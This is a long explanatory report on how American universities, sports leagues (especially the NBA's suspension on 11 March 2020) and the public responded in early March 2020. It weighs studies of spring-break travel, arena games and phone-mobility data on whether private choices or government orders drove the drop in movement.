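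Union College, in Schenectady, New York, had decided to hold final exams in person and teach online for two weeks after the break. On 12 March, the day it was to announce this plan, a staff member tested positive. Within hours, the college moved exams online and told students to pack as if they would not return.

Prairie View A&M, a historically black public university near Houston, stayed open until 17 March. Its president, Ruth Simmons, had watched other universities close, but some of her students had unreliable internet at home, and many relied on the campus for food and safety. A private company ran the student housing and had indicated that it would not refund room and board, so the university would face a large bill if it sent students home. By the time Simmons pressed for a decision, the White House had issued its 15-day guidelines.

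### Did universities copy one another?

Sociologists use the term "institutional isomorphism" for the tendency of organizations in the same field to become alike, either because an authority pushes them or because they copy their peers when unsure what to do. Cevasco and colleagues suggest it may explain the rush of 11 to 13 March. *Tracking Campus Responses to the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), an early draft that had not been peer reviewed, covers more than 1,400 colleges and finds suggestive evidence that they both responded to pressure from state governments and used the closures of similar colleges as a guide.

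The strongest evidence that local danger did not determine the timing comes from a second paper on the same 575 universities, *Survival analysis of factors affecting the timing of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical interventions* (Cevasco, Roess and colleagues, 2021). It sorted the universities into four groups by the number of confirmed cases in their state on the day they announced the move online. The average ranged from 3 cases in the lowest group to 339 in the highest, yet the average announcement date was 11 or 12 March in all four. If presidents had been waiting for local cases to reach some level, the case counts should have been similar and the dates different. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that local epidemiology was a main driver.

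Medical expertise on campus does not seem to have mattered much, since universities with a medical school, hospital or public health program moved online no earlier than others. Universities in congressional districts held by Democrats moved earlier than those in Republican districts. State emergency declarations and stay-at-home orders had no statistically significant effect on timing, but the analysis lacked data on city and county orders.

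Universities could have acted within days of each other without copying, because every president was reading the same news. On 11 March WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, Trump restricted travel from Europe and the NBA suspended its season. Union's president, David Harris, told Ellis that the events of that evening made him more confident in a plan his college had chosen the day before. Chodosh's account is better evidence of copying, because other closures changed his sense of urgency while his campus still had no cases. Both men spoke a few weeks later, when closing had come to look like the obvious choice. Copying probably explains some of the speed, as it would under a threshold model, in which each organization acts once enough others have. But nobody has separated its effect from that of the news.

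### Public universities and the state

Of the 575 universities, 409 were public, and in many states the governor appoints most of a public university's board. Berkeley and the University of Washington, both public, closed their classrooms before their governors required it. In New York, Governor Andrew Cuomo himself announced on 11 March that the state and New York City public university systems would move to remote teaching. Closures at public universities should therefore not be counted as the private sector acting in place of government.

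Private universities moved somewhat sooner than public ones. Cevasco and colleagues compared the rates at which the two groups acted over time, adjusting for factors such as local politics and state case counts. Public universities announced online teaching at 0.79 times the rate of private ones (hazard ratio, 95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.98). The difference was larger and clearer for discouraging campus housing, where the hazard ratio was 0.50.

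### Student travel and the spread of the disease

Students were at low risk of dying from COVID-19 but could infect people at higher risk. Economists call this an externality, a harm that falls on someone other than the person making the decision. Mangrum and Niekamp (2020), in *JUE Insight*, tried to measure it using the dates of spring break, a week-long holiday when many American students travel.

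Universities had set their spring break dates long before the pandemic, so the dates were not a response to the virus. The researchers collected them for 1,326 universities with 7.5 million students. At 213 universities, the break ended before 9 March, when only nine universities had suspended classes, so students traveled and then came back. At the other 1,113, students left for the break or because of the closures, and most did not return. Phone location data confirmed the pattern. During an early break, phones that normally spent the night on campus were 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be over 50 kilometers away, and they returned afterwards.

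Mangrum and Niekamp then compared 120 counties where at least a quarter of college students had an early break with 635 other college counties. They measured the growth of confirmed cases over a week as

ln(cases at the end + 1) − ln(cases at the start + 1),

where adding one lets the formula handle counties with no cases. Their method, called difference-in-differences, asks whether the gap in growth between the two groups of counties changed after students returned. This removes permanent differences between counties as well as trends common to all of them.

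Growth did not differ significantly between the two groups of counties in the two weeks before 8 March. It was 2.1 percentage points higher in the early-break counties in the first week after students returned, and 3.6 points higher in the second. The difference in growth then faded as campuses emptied. By 30 April, the early-break counties had 20% more confirmed cases per person. The first-week difference was 3.9 points where many students had traveled by air, and about 3.3 points where many had been to New York City or popular parts of Florida. This pattern is consistent with returning travelers bringing the virus with them. Deaths also appeared to grow faster in the early-break counties from the third week, but the statistical evidence is weaker.

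The two sets of counties may have differed in some other way, which is the main weakness of the study. Early-break counties were more densely populated on average, but only because of three outliers, and leaving them out did not change the result. Testing was scarce everywhere, so confirmed cases understate infections. The study is still good evidence that students returning from trips spread the disease around their campuses.

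The study does not show that sending students home reduced transmission overall. It measured cases in the university's county, so if a student left Boston for a parent's house in Ohio, any infections she caused there would not be counted in the Boston figures. Niekamp made this point in WEIS Radio's *Spring breakers may have brought COVID-19 back to their communities, study says*, noting that many students went home after their classes were canceled. Students at early-break universities may have caught the virus on a trip, returned to a dormitory, and carried it to their families when the campus closed a week later.

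There are reasons to expect some net benefit from moving classes online and sending students home. Dormitories and lecture halls bring very large numbers of people together. A study of Cornell cited by Mangrum and Niekamp found that the average student shared classes with 529 others in a term. A family home has far fewer people, but some of them are likely to be over 50. Moving classes online while letting students stay, as the University of Washington did, removed the classroom contacts without requiring students to travel. Nobody followed students from campus to home on a national scale, so it is unknown which approach led to fewer infections.

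Two smaller studies suggest that students did not always infect many people outside their own circle. Lewis, Sanchez and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 Outbreak Among College Students After a Spring Break Trip to Mexico*, traced students from Austin, Texas, who traveled from 14 to 19 March, just after most universities had suspended classes. They found infections in 60 of 183 travelers, but in only one of 13 household contacts and three of 35 other contacts. Health officials and the university had traced the group promptly, which most places could not do that month. *Large university with high COVID-19 incidence is not associated with excess cases* finds that the return of about 30,000 undergraduates to Penn State in the autumn of 2020 was not associated with excess cases among the county's other residents. By then the university had distancing in its classrooms, which no campus had in early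 March.

### Liberty University

Liberty University, a private evangelical university in Lynchburg, Virginia, invited students to return to their dormitories after spring break. Its president, Jerry Falwell Jr., had planned to keep classes in person, but the university moved most of them online in mid-March, after Virginia's governor, Ralph Northam, banned gatherings of more than 100 people. About 1,900 of the roughly 15,000 students who studied on campus returned in the week of 23 March. Falwell argued that nearly all of the students were young and at low risk, and that they had paid for their room and board.

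Prairie View and the University of Washington also let students live on campus, so Liberty's policy was less unusual than the publicity suggested. Liberty differed in bringing students back in late March from a break they had spent in many places. Mangrum and Niekamp's results suggest that this put the surrounding county at risk, and Falwell's argument about the students' own low risk did not address that risk. Lynchburg's mayor and Northam criticized the decision, and on 30 March Northam ordered all colleges in the state to stop teaching in person.

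No large outbreak at Liberty came to light. The New York Times reported on 29 March that nearly a dozen students had symptoms suggesting COVID-19, according to the doctor who ran the student health service. The university disputed the account and said that no student living on campus had been diagnosed that term. Tests were scarce, so the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that there were no infections. Most dormitory places were also empty, because seven out of eight students had stayed away even though the university had said they could return.

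## Sports leagues: the NBA's suspension and the leagues that followed

The NBA suspended its season on the evening of 11 March 2020, during the same three days that most large American universities announced they were moving online. For many Americans, the suspension marked the start of the pandemic. No government had ordered the league to stop, but its teams had played in full arenas until that evening, in some cities against the advice of local health officials.

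### The NBA's preparations

Adam Silver, the NBA's commissioner, had an unusually early warning. On 23 January, the day the Chinese government locked down Wuhan, he decided to close the league's offices in China. Six days later, according to *'He's got it'* (Holmes and MacMahon, 2025), an oral history of the shutdown, Silver ran into the virologist David Ho at a game in Brooklyn. Ho told him that the restaurants in Chinatown were empty because Chinese Americans knew much more than the general public about what was happening in China. The next morning Silver asked him to advise the league, and Ho agreed.

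The NBA sent its teams a first memo on 31 January, when the United States had six known COVID-19 cases, and three more memos in late February. On 6 March it told them to prepare for the possibility of games without fans.

Arenas stayed open to fans despite these preparations. On 10 March, officials in Philadelphia advised people to avoid gatherings of more than 5,000. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported that the city's largest indoor arena, home to its basketball and hockey teams, still opened to fans for a hockey game that night.

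### 11 March, hour by hour

The Ivy League canceled its basketball tournaments the day before the NBA suspended its season. At a congressional hearing the next morning, a representative asked Anthony Fauci, the federal government's best-known infectious disease expert, whether the NBA was underreacting or the Ivy League was overreacting. Fauci answered that he would recommend against large crowds, and that if this meant NBA games with nobody watching, "so be it", according to the Associated Press's *NBA suspends season until further notice over coronavirus* (2020).

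Around noon Rick Welts, the president of the Golden State Warriors, went to see San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, and asked her to allow fans at the team's home game the next night. She refused because the city was about to ban gatherings of 1,000 or more. Because of the ban, the Warriors planned to play in an empty arena, which would have been the NBA's first game without fans since the outbreak began.

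In Washington, D.C., DC Health (2020) recommended that organizers postpone or cancel non-essential gatherings of 1,000 or more until the end of March. But Monumental Sports & Entertainment, which owns the city's basketball team, the Wizards, and its National Hockey League (NHL) team, the Capitals, announced that their games would stay open to spectators "at the current direction of the NBA and NHL".

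Monumental's head, Ted Leonsis, gave his side a day later in a blog post, reproduced in Russian Machine Never Breaks' *Capitals games to go on as scheduled despite DC health officials urging* (2020). He wrote that he had "strongly advocated" for games without fans, but that the leagues continued because the city's recommendation was not a mandate. The seasons had stopped by then, which made it easier to claim he had been cautious, and Monumental Sports & Entertainment's original statement contains no such request. According to WUSA9, Mayor Muriel Bowser had also weakened the city's advice by saying that she was not herself recommending the cancellation of major sporting events.

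At 1 p.m. Silver met Michele Roberts, who led the players' union. Roberts says that she came prepared to demand that the league stop if any player tested positive, and that Silver agreed at once. Silver does not recall agreeing to this, but remembers raising the idea of a two-week break because teams might otherwise face different restrictions in each city.

At 4:30 p.m. he held a call with the owners of all 30 teams. They discussed a two-week break, but most were leaning toward playing without fans, the Associated Press reported. The league planned to decide on Thursday, 12 March, according to Deseret News.

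Rudy Gobert, a player for the Utah Jazz, was by then waiting for a test result in an Oklahoma City hotel. Two days earlier, he had deliberately touched reporters' microphones after a press conference as a joke about the new precautions. He fell ill the next day, as the Jazz were traveling to Oklahoma City for a game. Coronavirus tests were scarce in Oklahoma, and the team's medical staff did not think they could get one for him just because he played in the NBA. Doctors first ruled out strep throat, influenza and a panel of other viruses. State health officials then decided he should have the test.

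Gobert's test came back positive at about 7:50 p.m., minutes before the game was due to start. He was still at the hotel, but 18,203 people were in the arena, including Oklahoma's governor, Kevin Stitt, who had brought his ten-year-old son and heard the news by phone from his health director. At 8:10 a Thunder official ran onto the court to stop the referees from starting the game. The teams went back to their locker rooms while the halftime singer entertained the crowd. At 8:37 the announcer, without mentioning the virus, told the fans that the game was off "due to unforeseen circumstances" and that they were all safe.

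The public learned about Gobert from a reporter's tweet at 9:27 p.m. Five minutes later the NBA announced that a Jazz player had tested positive and that it would suspend the season after that night's games. Games in Atlanta, Miami and Dallas continued to the end. The league called off the last game, in Sacramento, before it started because one of the referees had worked a Jazz game that Monday. Some of the players there had already decided not to play.

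On the day the NBA suspended its season, the United States had about 1,267 confirmed cases and 38 deaths (Zaru, 2020, *An unexpected loss*). The White House published its social distancing guidelines five days later.

### Silver's own account

Silver gave his fullest explanation a year later, in the interview reported in Axios' *NBA commissioner Adam Silver's 11th-hour choice on COVID suspension*. When he heard about the test, the league consulted Oklahoma City's health authorities. "The first question was, have we been ordered to shut down?" he recalled. No order had come yet. He realized then that he had no more time to deliberate. There was no time for a board meeting either, so he used his own authority to suspend operations.

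Silver had given a different account in a television interview the day after the suspension, which Deseret News quotes. He said that this "should not be a business decision", and that public health experts in Oklahoma City and the team doctors had conferred and decided against playing. The two accounts are compatible if the doctors decided about one game and Silver decided about the season. Still, he sounds as if he was following medical advice in the interview and acting alone in the later account.

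On the day he suspended the season, NBA commissioner Adam Silver spent part of the afternoon asking all 30 owners for their views. He had been consulting the virologist David Ho for six weeks, and Anthony Fauci had recommended against large crowds that morning. Axios' summary, which has Silver deciding without input from the board or guidance from major health organizations, understates how much advice he had.

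The government was also closer to the decision than the word "private" implies. A state laboratory had produced the test result, and the governor was standing beside the Thunder's owner, Clay Bennett, when Bennett phoned Silver. By Silver's account, Bennett said that he and the governor wanted to know the commissioner's decision. The governor could have tried to stop the game himself, but he was waiting for Silver to do it.

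None of them knew how dangerous the situation was. Silver told ESPN that it "wasn't clear" to him whether they were making the right decision. The league's teams had taken in $8.8 billion in the 2018–19 season, according to *In focus* (Oh, 2020), and Silver said 55,000 people's livelihoods were affected. He first expected the break to last about two weeks, then at least 30 days, but the NBA did not play again until the summer.

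### The leagues that followed

Within a day of the NBA's suspension, nearly every major American league had stopped. On 12 March the NHL and Major League Soccer suspended their seasons, and Major League Baseball (MLB) canceled its remaining preseason games and delayed the start of its season by two weeks. The NCAA, which governs American college sports, had announced on 11 March that it would hold its national basketball tournaments with almost no spectators, but it canceled them the next day. Also on 12 March, organizers in New York called off a college tournament game between St. John's and Creighton at halftime.

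| Date (March 2020) | League or event | Decision | Known infection among players or coaches? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ivy League | Cancels basketball tournaments | No |
| 10–13 | Cheltenham Festival, England | Goes ahead with crowds | No |
| 11 | NBA | Suspends season | Yes |
| 12 | NHL | Suspends season | No |
| 12 | MLB | Cancels preseason games, delays season | No |
| 12 | NCAA | Cancels basketball tournaments | No |
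| 13 | Premier League, England | Suspends season | Yes |
| 14 | UFC | Holds event without spectators | No |

The NHL is the clearest case of one league following another. On the night of 11 March it was still consulting medical experts and expected to give an update the next day, according to MPR News' *NBA suspends season amid coronavirus; NHL 'evaluating options'*. When its commissioner, Gary Bettman, announced the suspension, he cited Gobert's positive test and the many arenas and locker rooms that the two leagues share. The test suggested that NHL players might also have been exposed, which gave the league a reason to stop beyond the NBA's example. Baseball and college basketball had less direct reason to think their players were exposed, so the NBA's example probably influenced them more. But governments were also acting. Ohio and New York both announced bans on large gatherings on 12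 March, and some of the leagues' teams would soon have been unable to admit fans whatever their commissioners decided.

### The Premier League and the British government

England's top soccer league stopped while the government was still allowing crowds. On the evening of Thursday 12 March, the Premier League said all of that weekend's games would go ahead, in line with government advice, although the top leagues in Italy, Spain and France had already stopped (TNT Sports' *Premier League to convene emergency meeting on Friday after Mikel Arteta positive*). According to BuzzFeed, the advice at that point was that banning mass gatherings would bring little benefit. Later that evening Arsenal announced that its head coach, Mikel Arteta, had tested positive, and the league called an emergency meeting.

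The Premier League's clubs voted unanimously on Friday to suspend the season until 4 April. By then a Chelsea player, Callum Hudson-Odoi, had also tested positive, and Everton had told its whole first-team squad to isolate, according to AFP's *Premier League suspended until April 4 amid coronavirus outbreak* (2020). The English Football League, which runs the three divisions below the Premier League, said it stopped because a growing number of clubs were isolating their players and staff, according to Oman Observer's *English Premier League suspended due to coronavirus*.

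The Premier League suspended play three days before the government advised people to avoid non-essential contact and ten days before it announced a lockdown. About twelve hours before the vote to suspend, the league was still relying on official advice to keep playing. It changed course because of infections at its own clubs, so the early suspension is hard to credit to foresight. With several squads in isolation, the league could not have played a full set of matches that weekend anyway.

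### Events that went ahead

Organizers without an infected star athlete could still hold their events, and some did. The Cheltenham Festival, four days of horse racing in the west of England, drew about 250,000 visitors between 10 and 13 March. On 11 March Liverpool played Atlético Madrid at home in the Champions League, Europe's main club competition, in front of more than 50,000 people. Cases in Madrid had already risen sharply, schools there were shut, and Spanish domestic matches had no spectators, but Atlético's supporters could still travel to England and sit in a full stadium.

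A report by British members of parliament later linked the two events to 78 deaths, according to Sky Sports (2021). The total includes an estimated 37 extra deaths at hospitals near Cheltenham and 41 at hospitals near Liverpool, roughly a month after each event. Nobody traced the infections behind these deaths to a racegoer or a soccer fan. The estimate is a reasonable sign of harm, but the exact number deserves little weight because people in both places were also mixing in pubs, on trains and at work that week.

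Both events were legal, and the government's advice supported holding them, which gave organizers who relied on it the wrong signal. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* concludes that the United Kingdom's four governments failed to act promptly and effectively before the lockdown.

The UFC, an American mixed martial arts company, tried hardest to continue. On 13 March it was the only major US-based sports organization still planning to compete that weekend, and it held its event in Brazil without spectators. Its president, Dana White, then planned an event for April on tribal land in California, where the state's stay-at-home order might not have applied. He dropped the plan on 9 April, after executives at ESPN, the UFC's broadcaster, and Disney, ESPN's parent company, asked him to. The UFC resumed in Florida on 9 May, again without spectators,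 and was among the first major American sports organizations to return.

### How far the NBA led

The NBA acted before government orders in nearly every city where it played, although in Ohio and New York it did so by only about a day. It acted after health officials in Washington and Philadelphia had given their advice, and after Fauci had given his, though the league had only hours to consider Fauci's. It also acted a day after the Ivy League, which had canceled its tournaments with no known infection among its players but had far less money at stake.

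Gobert's test clearly determined the timing of the NBA's suspension. *The NBA Made the Only Move It Could* (Beck, 2020) set out the problem the next day. If one player was infected, his team had to quarantine, then the team it had last played, then that team's recent opponents, and in a league of 30 teams this would soon reach everyone. The Jazz had played Toronto on Monday and had been on a four-game road trip before that. The league could not keep a normal schedule after the result, so its decision is little evidence of how much money it would have given up to protect its fans.

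The NBA would probably have stopped within days even without Gobert's positive test. Silver had raised a two-week break twice that afternoon, and Roberts says that if he had resisted a suspension, she would likely have recommended that players refuse to play. A second Jazz player, Donovan Mitchell, tested positive the next morning. The Salt Lake Tribune's *‘A wild ride’* (2021) argues that if it had not been Gobert, someone else would have tested positive days later. But the owners preferred that afternoon to play in empty arenas, and without a positive test the league might have done so for a week or so.

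The NBA deserves credit for the scope of its decision. Silver suspended the whole league less than two hours after learning of the result, when he could have canceled one game, quarantined one team and waited for Thursday's discussion. He also made the reason public, so other leagues had both information and an example. His six weeks of preparation probably helped, since he and the owners had already discussed a suspension. Silver told ESPN that he was less proud of shutting down first than of finding a safe way to restart that summer.

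### What the suspensions did to public opinion and behavior

Morning Consult's *Sports Shutdowns Have Strong Public Support Amid Coronavirus Pandemic* (2020) reports a survey of 2,201 American adults on 12 and 13 March, with a margin of error of two percentage points. Nearly three-quarters had heard at least something about the NBA's suspension, compared with 70% for the NCAA's cancellation, 60% for baseball's delay and 57% for the NHL's suspension. About two-thirds thought the leagues had done the right thing, as did about three-quarters of those aged 65 and over. Only 28% expected the shutdowns to significantly affect their daily lives.

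The survey did not measure whether anyone stayed home as a result. Several people close to events think the suspension changed minds. Vivek Murthy, a former surgeon general who was advising the NBA, called it "a powerful signal". There is some direct evidence from the arena in Oklahoma City, whose event manager says Cher and the Harlem Globetrotters canceled their appearances within an hour. But they were due to perform in the same building and would have had reason to cancel anyway.

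No study seems to have isolated the suspension's effect on how people behaved. Doing so would be difficult because it reached the whole country at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. The suspension also came half an hour after President Trump began a televised address announcing restrictions on travel from Europe, and 18 minutes after the actor Tom Hanks announced that he was infected.

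The nearest evidence concerns other kinds of news. Nguyen, Lozano Rojas and colleagues (2020) used smart-device data to study how people responded to state and local government actions. They found that early actions that mainly conveyed information affected movement more than stay-at-home orders did. Announcements of a first local case, emergency declarations and school closures reduced movement by 1–5% after five days and by 7–45% after 20 days. If people respond to information in this way, they may well have responded to the NBA's announcement too, but this is an inference from a different kind of event, and the ranges are wide.

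Front Office Sports' *NBA Aims to Lead Leagues With Unified Response To Coronavirus* reports more than 46 million views of the public health videos that the league released after the suspension, but view counts do not show that anyone changed their behavior. University of Manitoba's *COVID-19's impact on NBA fans* describes a survey of 395 fans during the suspension, in which the most obsessive fans were the most distressed. The survey measured how fans coped, but not their contact with other people.

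### Earlier games and local deaths

There is better evidence on the effect of the games played before the suspensions. *Mass gatherings contributed to early COVID‐19 mortality* (Ahammer, Halla and Lackner, 2023) compared later deaths in groups of counties around NBA and NHL arenas according to the number of games scheduled there between 1 and 11 March. Like the spring break dates that Mangrum and Niekamp used, these schedules had been fixed before the pandemic. In the 2020 version of the study, each additional game raised the cumulative number of COVID-19 deaths in the affected counties by 11%.

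Counting deaths instead of confirmed cases made the shortage of tests matter less. The main concern with this kind of comparison is that cities with more teams host more games, and those cities tend to be large, dense and well connected. New York, for example, has several teams in the two leagues and also had by far the worst early outbreak in the country. The number of teams in a city is therefore not random with respect to the virus, even though the schedule is. The result also applies only to indoor games, as the economists caution in their summary for VoxEU. The risk may be lower outdoors, so the result cannot settle the argument about Cheltenham or Liverpool.

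A second group of economists studied nearly the same question and got much larger and much less stable estimates. Their early draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Covid cost of professional sports events* (2020), estimated that hosting one more NBA or NHL game led to 783 more cases and 52 more deaths by mid-May. The published version, *Effects of large gatherings on the COVID-19 epidemic* (Carlin, Minard and colleagues, 2021), put the effect of one more game in March at 7,520 cases and 658 deaths, almost thirteen times as many deaths as in the draft.

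The estimate of 658 deaths per game is hard to believe as an average. The two leagues played well over 100 games in the United States in the first eleven days of March. At that rate, 100 games would account for about 66,000 deaths, when the whole country had recorded fewer than 100,000 by the middle of May. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that each game increased deaths by 11%. For 658 deaths to be an 11% increase, the area around the arena would already need about 6,000 deaths, and only the New York area had that many that spring. Most likely New York's outbreak raises the average, and the number of games is partly a proxy for other features of big cities.

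Crowded indoor games in early March probably killed people, but nobody knows how many to within a factor of ten. The draft's claim that the deaths from a game far outweighed the enjoyment of it holds despite this uncertainty. American government agencies at the time valued preventing one death at roughly $10 million. Even a tenth of the draft's estimate would be about five deaths, or $50 million, which is much more than fans pay for tickets to an ordinary game.

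These estimates do not show how many lives the suspension saved, because by 12 March the alternative was no longer a full arena. Most owners were already leaning toward games without fans, and cities and states were starting to ban crowds. Compared with playing in empty arenas, suspending the season protected only the players, the staff and the people they met, who numbered at most a few thousand on any given night. Closing the arenas to fans would have provided nearly all of the benefit of keeping 18,000 fans apart, and the league could have done that on 6 March, when it told its teams to prepare for games without fans.

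## When people began to stay home: the phone-location record

Leagues, universities and technology companies controlled only a small part of the contact between Americans in March 2020. Most contact took place in shops, restaurants, workplaces and homes, where millions of people made their own decisions without announcing them. Several research teams used phone-location records to estimate when people began to stay home and compared that date with the dates of official orders.

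### How phones become mobility data

Mobility data are counts of movement or visits based on the locations of many phones. Each team defined a visit, a trip or a day at home differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

Cronin and Evans (2021), two economists at the University of Notre Dame, used data from SafeGraph in *Total shutdowns, targeted restrictions, or individual responsibility*. SafeGraph collects locations from about 40 million American phones whose owners have agreed to share them, and counts visits to about 4 million known places. Cronin and Evans added up these visits by county and industry to measure foot traffic. A phone's "home" is the square, about 150 meters across, where it usually is at night over a six-week period. A phone that stays in that square all day counts as home all day.

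In *Mobile device location data reveal human mobility response to state-level stay-at-home orders*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2020) at the University of Maryland followed about 20 million people a day. *Human Mobility Trends during the COVID-19 Pandemic in the United States* (Lee, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes how the same institute turns raw locations into trips. Software groups each phone's location points into places where its owner spends time and infers which of them are home and work. It then works out when and where each trip started and ended. The researchers weight the sample to represent the population of each county and state. They count a person as staying home on any day without a trip to somewhere more than a mile away, so someone who walks to a corner shop, or runs three miles and finishes at the front door, still counts as staying home.

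*Anonymised and aggregated crowd level mobility data from mobile phones* (Jeffrey, Walters and colleagues, 2020) combined data from Facebook and the mobile network O2 for Britain. Facebook's app records a trip when a phone moves between map squares of about 25 square kilometers, so it misses most short errands. O2 records only which mast a phone is near, but it covers every phone on its network, including those without apps. *Early social distancing policies in Europe, changes in mobility* (Woskie, Hennessy and colleagues, 2021) used Google's Location History, which is off unless the user turns it on, to measure how many hours a day people in 27 countries spent away from home.

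Every result is a change from a baseline period that the researchers treat as normal. The Maryland team used January 2020, leaving out two holidays. Google compares each day with the same day of the week between 3 January and 6 February. The British team had Facebook data only from 10 March, so it used the week of 10 to 16 March. Its figures probably understate the full change, because some people may already have been staying home that week.

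None of these sources records whether people wore masks, how far apart they stood or whether they met anyone. An hour alone on a beach and an hour in a crowded bar both count as time away from home, and someone who goes out without their phone appears to be at home. Xiong and colleagues warn that their data may under-represent the young, the old and people with low incomes, who are less likely to own smartphones. Foot traffic falls whether a shop closes or its customers stay away, so a drop does not show whether the owner or the customers made the decision.

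Mobility data are still a useful proxy for contact. Woskie and colleagues found that when people spent 10% less time away from home, their country reported about 12% fewer new cases two weeks later, though the 95% confidence interval was wide (3.8% to 19.1%).

### Finding the date of the change

A structural break is a date when a series of numbers changes from one pattern to another. If restaurant visits are roughly steady for two months and then fall steeply, separate curves for the periods before and after the break will fit the data much better than a single curve.

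Cronin and Evans looked for such a date in 11 national series covering visits to ten kinds of establishment and the share of phones home all day. They tried every date from 15 February to 15 April as a possible break. In simplified form, the model for each possible break date c is

y(t) = f(t) + D(t) × g(t) + error,

where y(t) is the mobility measure on day t, and D(t) is 0 before c and 1 from c onward. The function f is a cubic curve in time with an adjustment for each day of the week, because people move around differently on a Saturday and a Tuesday. The function g is the change in that curve and in those adjustments after the break. If nothing changed on date c, g should be zero.

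They tested this with an F-statistic, which measures how much worse the model fits if g is forced to be zero, and chose the date with the highest value. Trying many dates makes a high value more likely by chance, so they used a stricter threshold than they would for a single date. All 11 series exceeded it, with breaks between 8 and 14 March.

The same test on each state gave similar dates. The share of phones that stayed home all day departed from its earlier pattern between 8 and 12 March in all 50 states and the District of Columbia. For high-risk places such as bars and churches, 80% of the state series shifted between 8 and 13 March. Visits to offices shifted on 13 or 14 March in 48 states, and visits to essential shops shifted on one of those two days in 46. The dates for parks and outdoor sports varied more.

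States had very different numbers of cases that week, so the similar dates suggest that people were reacting to the same national news. Universities had also announced their move online at about the same time, regardless of how many cases their states had.

Few people were under restrictive orders when the breaks occurred. Cronin and Evans calculated how much of the US population each type of measure covered:

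| Measure | Coverage of the US population |
|---|---|
| Emergency declaration | Everyone by 16 March |
| Closure of at least one public school in the county | 10% on 12 March, 50% on 15 March, 99% by 22 March |
| Statewide bans on restaurant dining, entertainment and large gatherings | Over 90% by 23 March |
| Stay-at-home order | None on 15 March, 50% by 24 March, 80% by 29 March |

Foot traffic began to drop before most restrictions, as the published paper says. The University of Notre Dame's July 2020 summary of the draft study went too far in saying that the drop began well before any state or local restrictions, because Santa Clara County, San Francisco and Ohio had all banned large gatherings by 12 March.

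A break date shows when a decline began, but not how much of it happened before the orders. Visits to nonessential shops fell by about 60% over roughly the next month, and all the series reached their lowest levels between 5 and 18 April, when most Americans were under stay-at-home orders.

### How much of the decline came from orders

Cronin and Evans estimated the effect of the orders by using the different dates on which counties came under them. They used difference-in-differences, as Mangrum and Niekamp did for spring break, to compare counties already under an order with counties that were not. The model included stay-at-home orders, emergency declarations, school closures, restaurant dining bans and entertainment bans together, and adjusted for weather and for the first local case and death.

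When Cronin and Evans looked at stay-at-home orders alone, movement seemed to change substantially before the orders began. Most of this early change disappeared once they also accounted for the other measures and the first local cases and deaths.

They then predicted movement 25 days after each county's emergency declaration, both with and without the orders. They credited private behavior with the part of the decline that the orders did not explain.

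| Outcome | Change from early March to the lowest or highest week | Share due to stay-at-home orders | Share due to private behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to bars, restaurants, hotels, churches and indoor entertainment | Down 67–84% | 2–7% | 83–97% |
| Visits to nonessential shops, offices and outdoor sports | Down 63–69% | 10–16% | 65–83% |
| Visits to parks and zoos | Down 63–69% | 11% | 98% |
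| Visits to essential shops | Down 41% | About 25% | 40–63% |
| Phones home all day | Up | About 25% | 40–63% |

In the last two rows, 40–63% is the range across both outcomes. The figures for parks add up to more than 100% because some people went to parks instead when schools and restaurants closed, which offset most of the effect of the stay-at-home orders.

People therefore cut back most on the riskiest places, largely without being ordered to. Stay-at-home orders most affected activities that people had not already given up, including trips to grocery stores, which the orders explicitly allowed. Cronin and Evans suggest that people may have learned from the orders how serious the local outbreak was, and that some had bought groceries only on the way home from work, a trip they no longer made.

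Staying home all day is the main exception to the explanation that people changed their behavior by private choice. In the 2020 draft, mandates accounted for just under 75% of the increase, according to the University of Notre Dame. In the published version, mandates account for between 37% and 60% of the change in this measure and in essential shopping. The higher figure is probably for staying home all day, because school closures had a large effect on it but no detectable effect on shop visits after two weeks. Most students, parents and school staff cannot stay home all day while schools are open, although they can avoid bars whenever they like.

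Visits to restaurants, hotels, offices and nonessential shops were lower a week after an emergency declaration, but this effect had gone by the second week. Nguyen and colleagues had found that declarations reduced movement for longer, so the evidence is mixed. Movement fell more after a county's first death than after any single policy, but it was usually falling before the death too, so Cronin and Evans do not treat the death as the cause.

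Bans on restaurant dining, the most precisely targeted measure, cut restaurant visits by about 11% after two weeks. In 455 counties that never had a stay-at-home order, the reduction reached about 20% after three and a half weeks, compared with a statistically insignificant 7% elsewhere. Takeout visits continued during the bans, so dining in probably fell more than total visits did.

The private share needs careful interpretation because it is what remains after subtracting the estimated effect of the orders. It includes every response to national news and to the White House's advice of 16 March, since these reached all counties at once. It also includes indirect effects of orders elsewhere. If California's stay-at-home order frightened Texans into staying home, the method would count their response as private. Cronin and Evans acknowledge that politicians may have acted sooner where residents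 were already more cautious, which could distort the estimated effect of the orders.

### The Maryland results

Xiong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from different data. Before California's order of 19 March, average daily trips per person nationwide had already fallen 15% from their January level. In mid-March, before the District of Columbia issued its order, the share of its residents staying home rose from 27% to 54% within two weeks. Of the 43 states with orders (counting the District), 8 had their largest drop in movement before their own order.

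The other 35 had their largest drop at the time of the order or later. An earlier version of the study, *Data-Driven Modeling Reveals the Impact of Stay-at-Home Orders on Human Mobility* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2020), shows how the decline built up. Two weeks before their orders, 21 of the 43 states had cut miles traveled per person by more than 10% from January. All 43 had done so one week before their orders, and all were down by more than 30% one week after.

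The District of Columbia had the highest share of people staying home in the country. Lee and colleagues found that the national share rose from 20% in early February to 35% in early April. It rose by an average of 4.3 percentage points between the week before a state's order and the week after, so a little over a quarter of the total increase came around the time of the orders, though the orders may not have caused all of it.

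Xiong and colleagues estimated that the orders reduced daily trips by 0.136 per person, or 4.9%, using a statistical model that adjusted for case counts, differences between states and general trends over time. The 4.9% is a share of all trips. The summary of the earlier version mistakenly describes it as less than 5% of the reduction in trips, which would be a much smaller effect. Lee and colleagues report that trips fell from 3.7 to 2.7 a day, so a reduction of 0.136 would be about 14% of the decline. That is within the 2–25% that Cronin and Evans attribute to stay-at-home orders.

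Orders backed by fines and possible jail cut daily trips by 0.167 per person, only a little more than the 0.122 cut from orders with no penalty or none specified.

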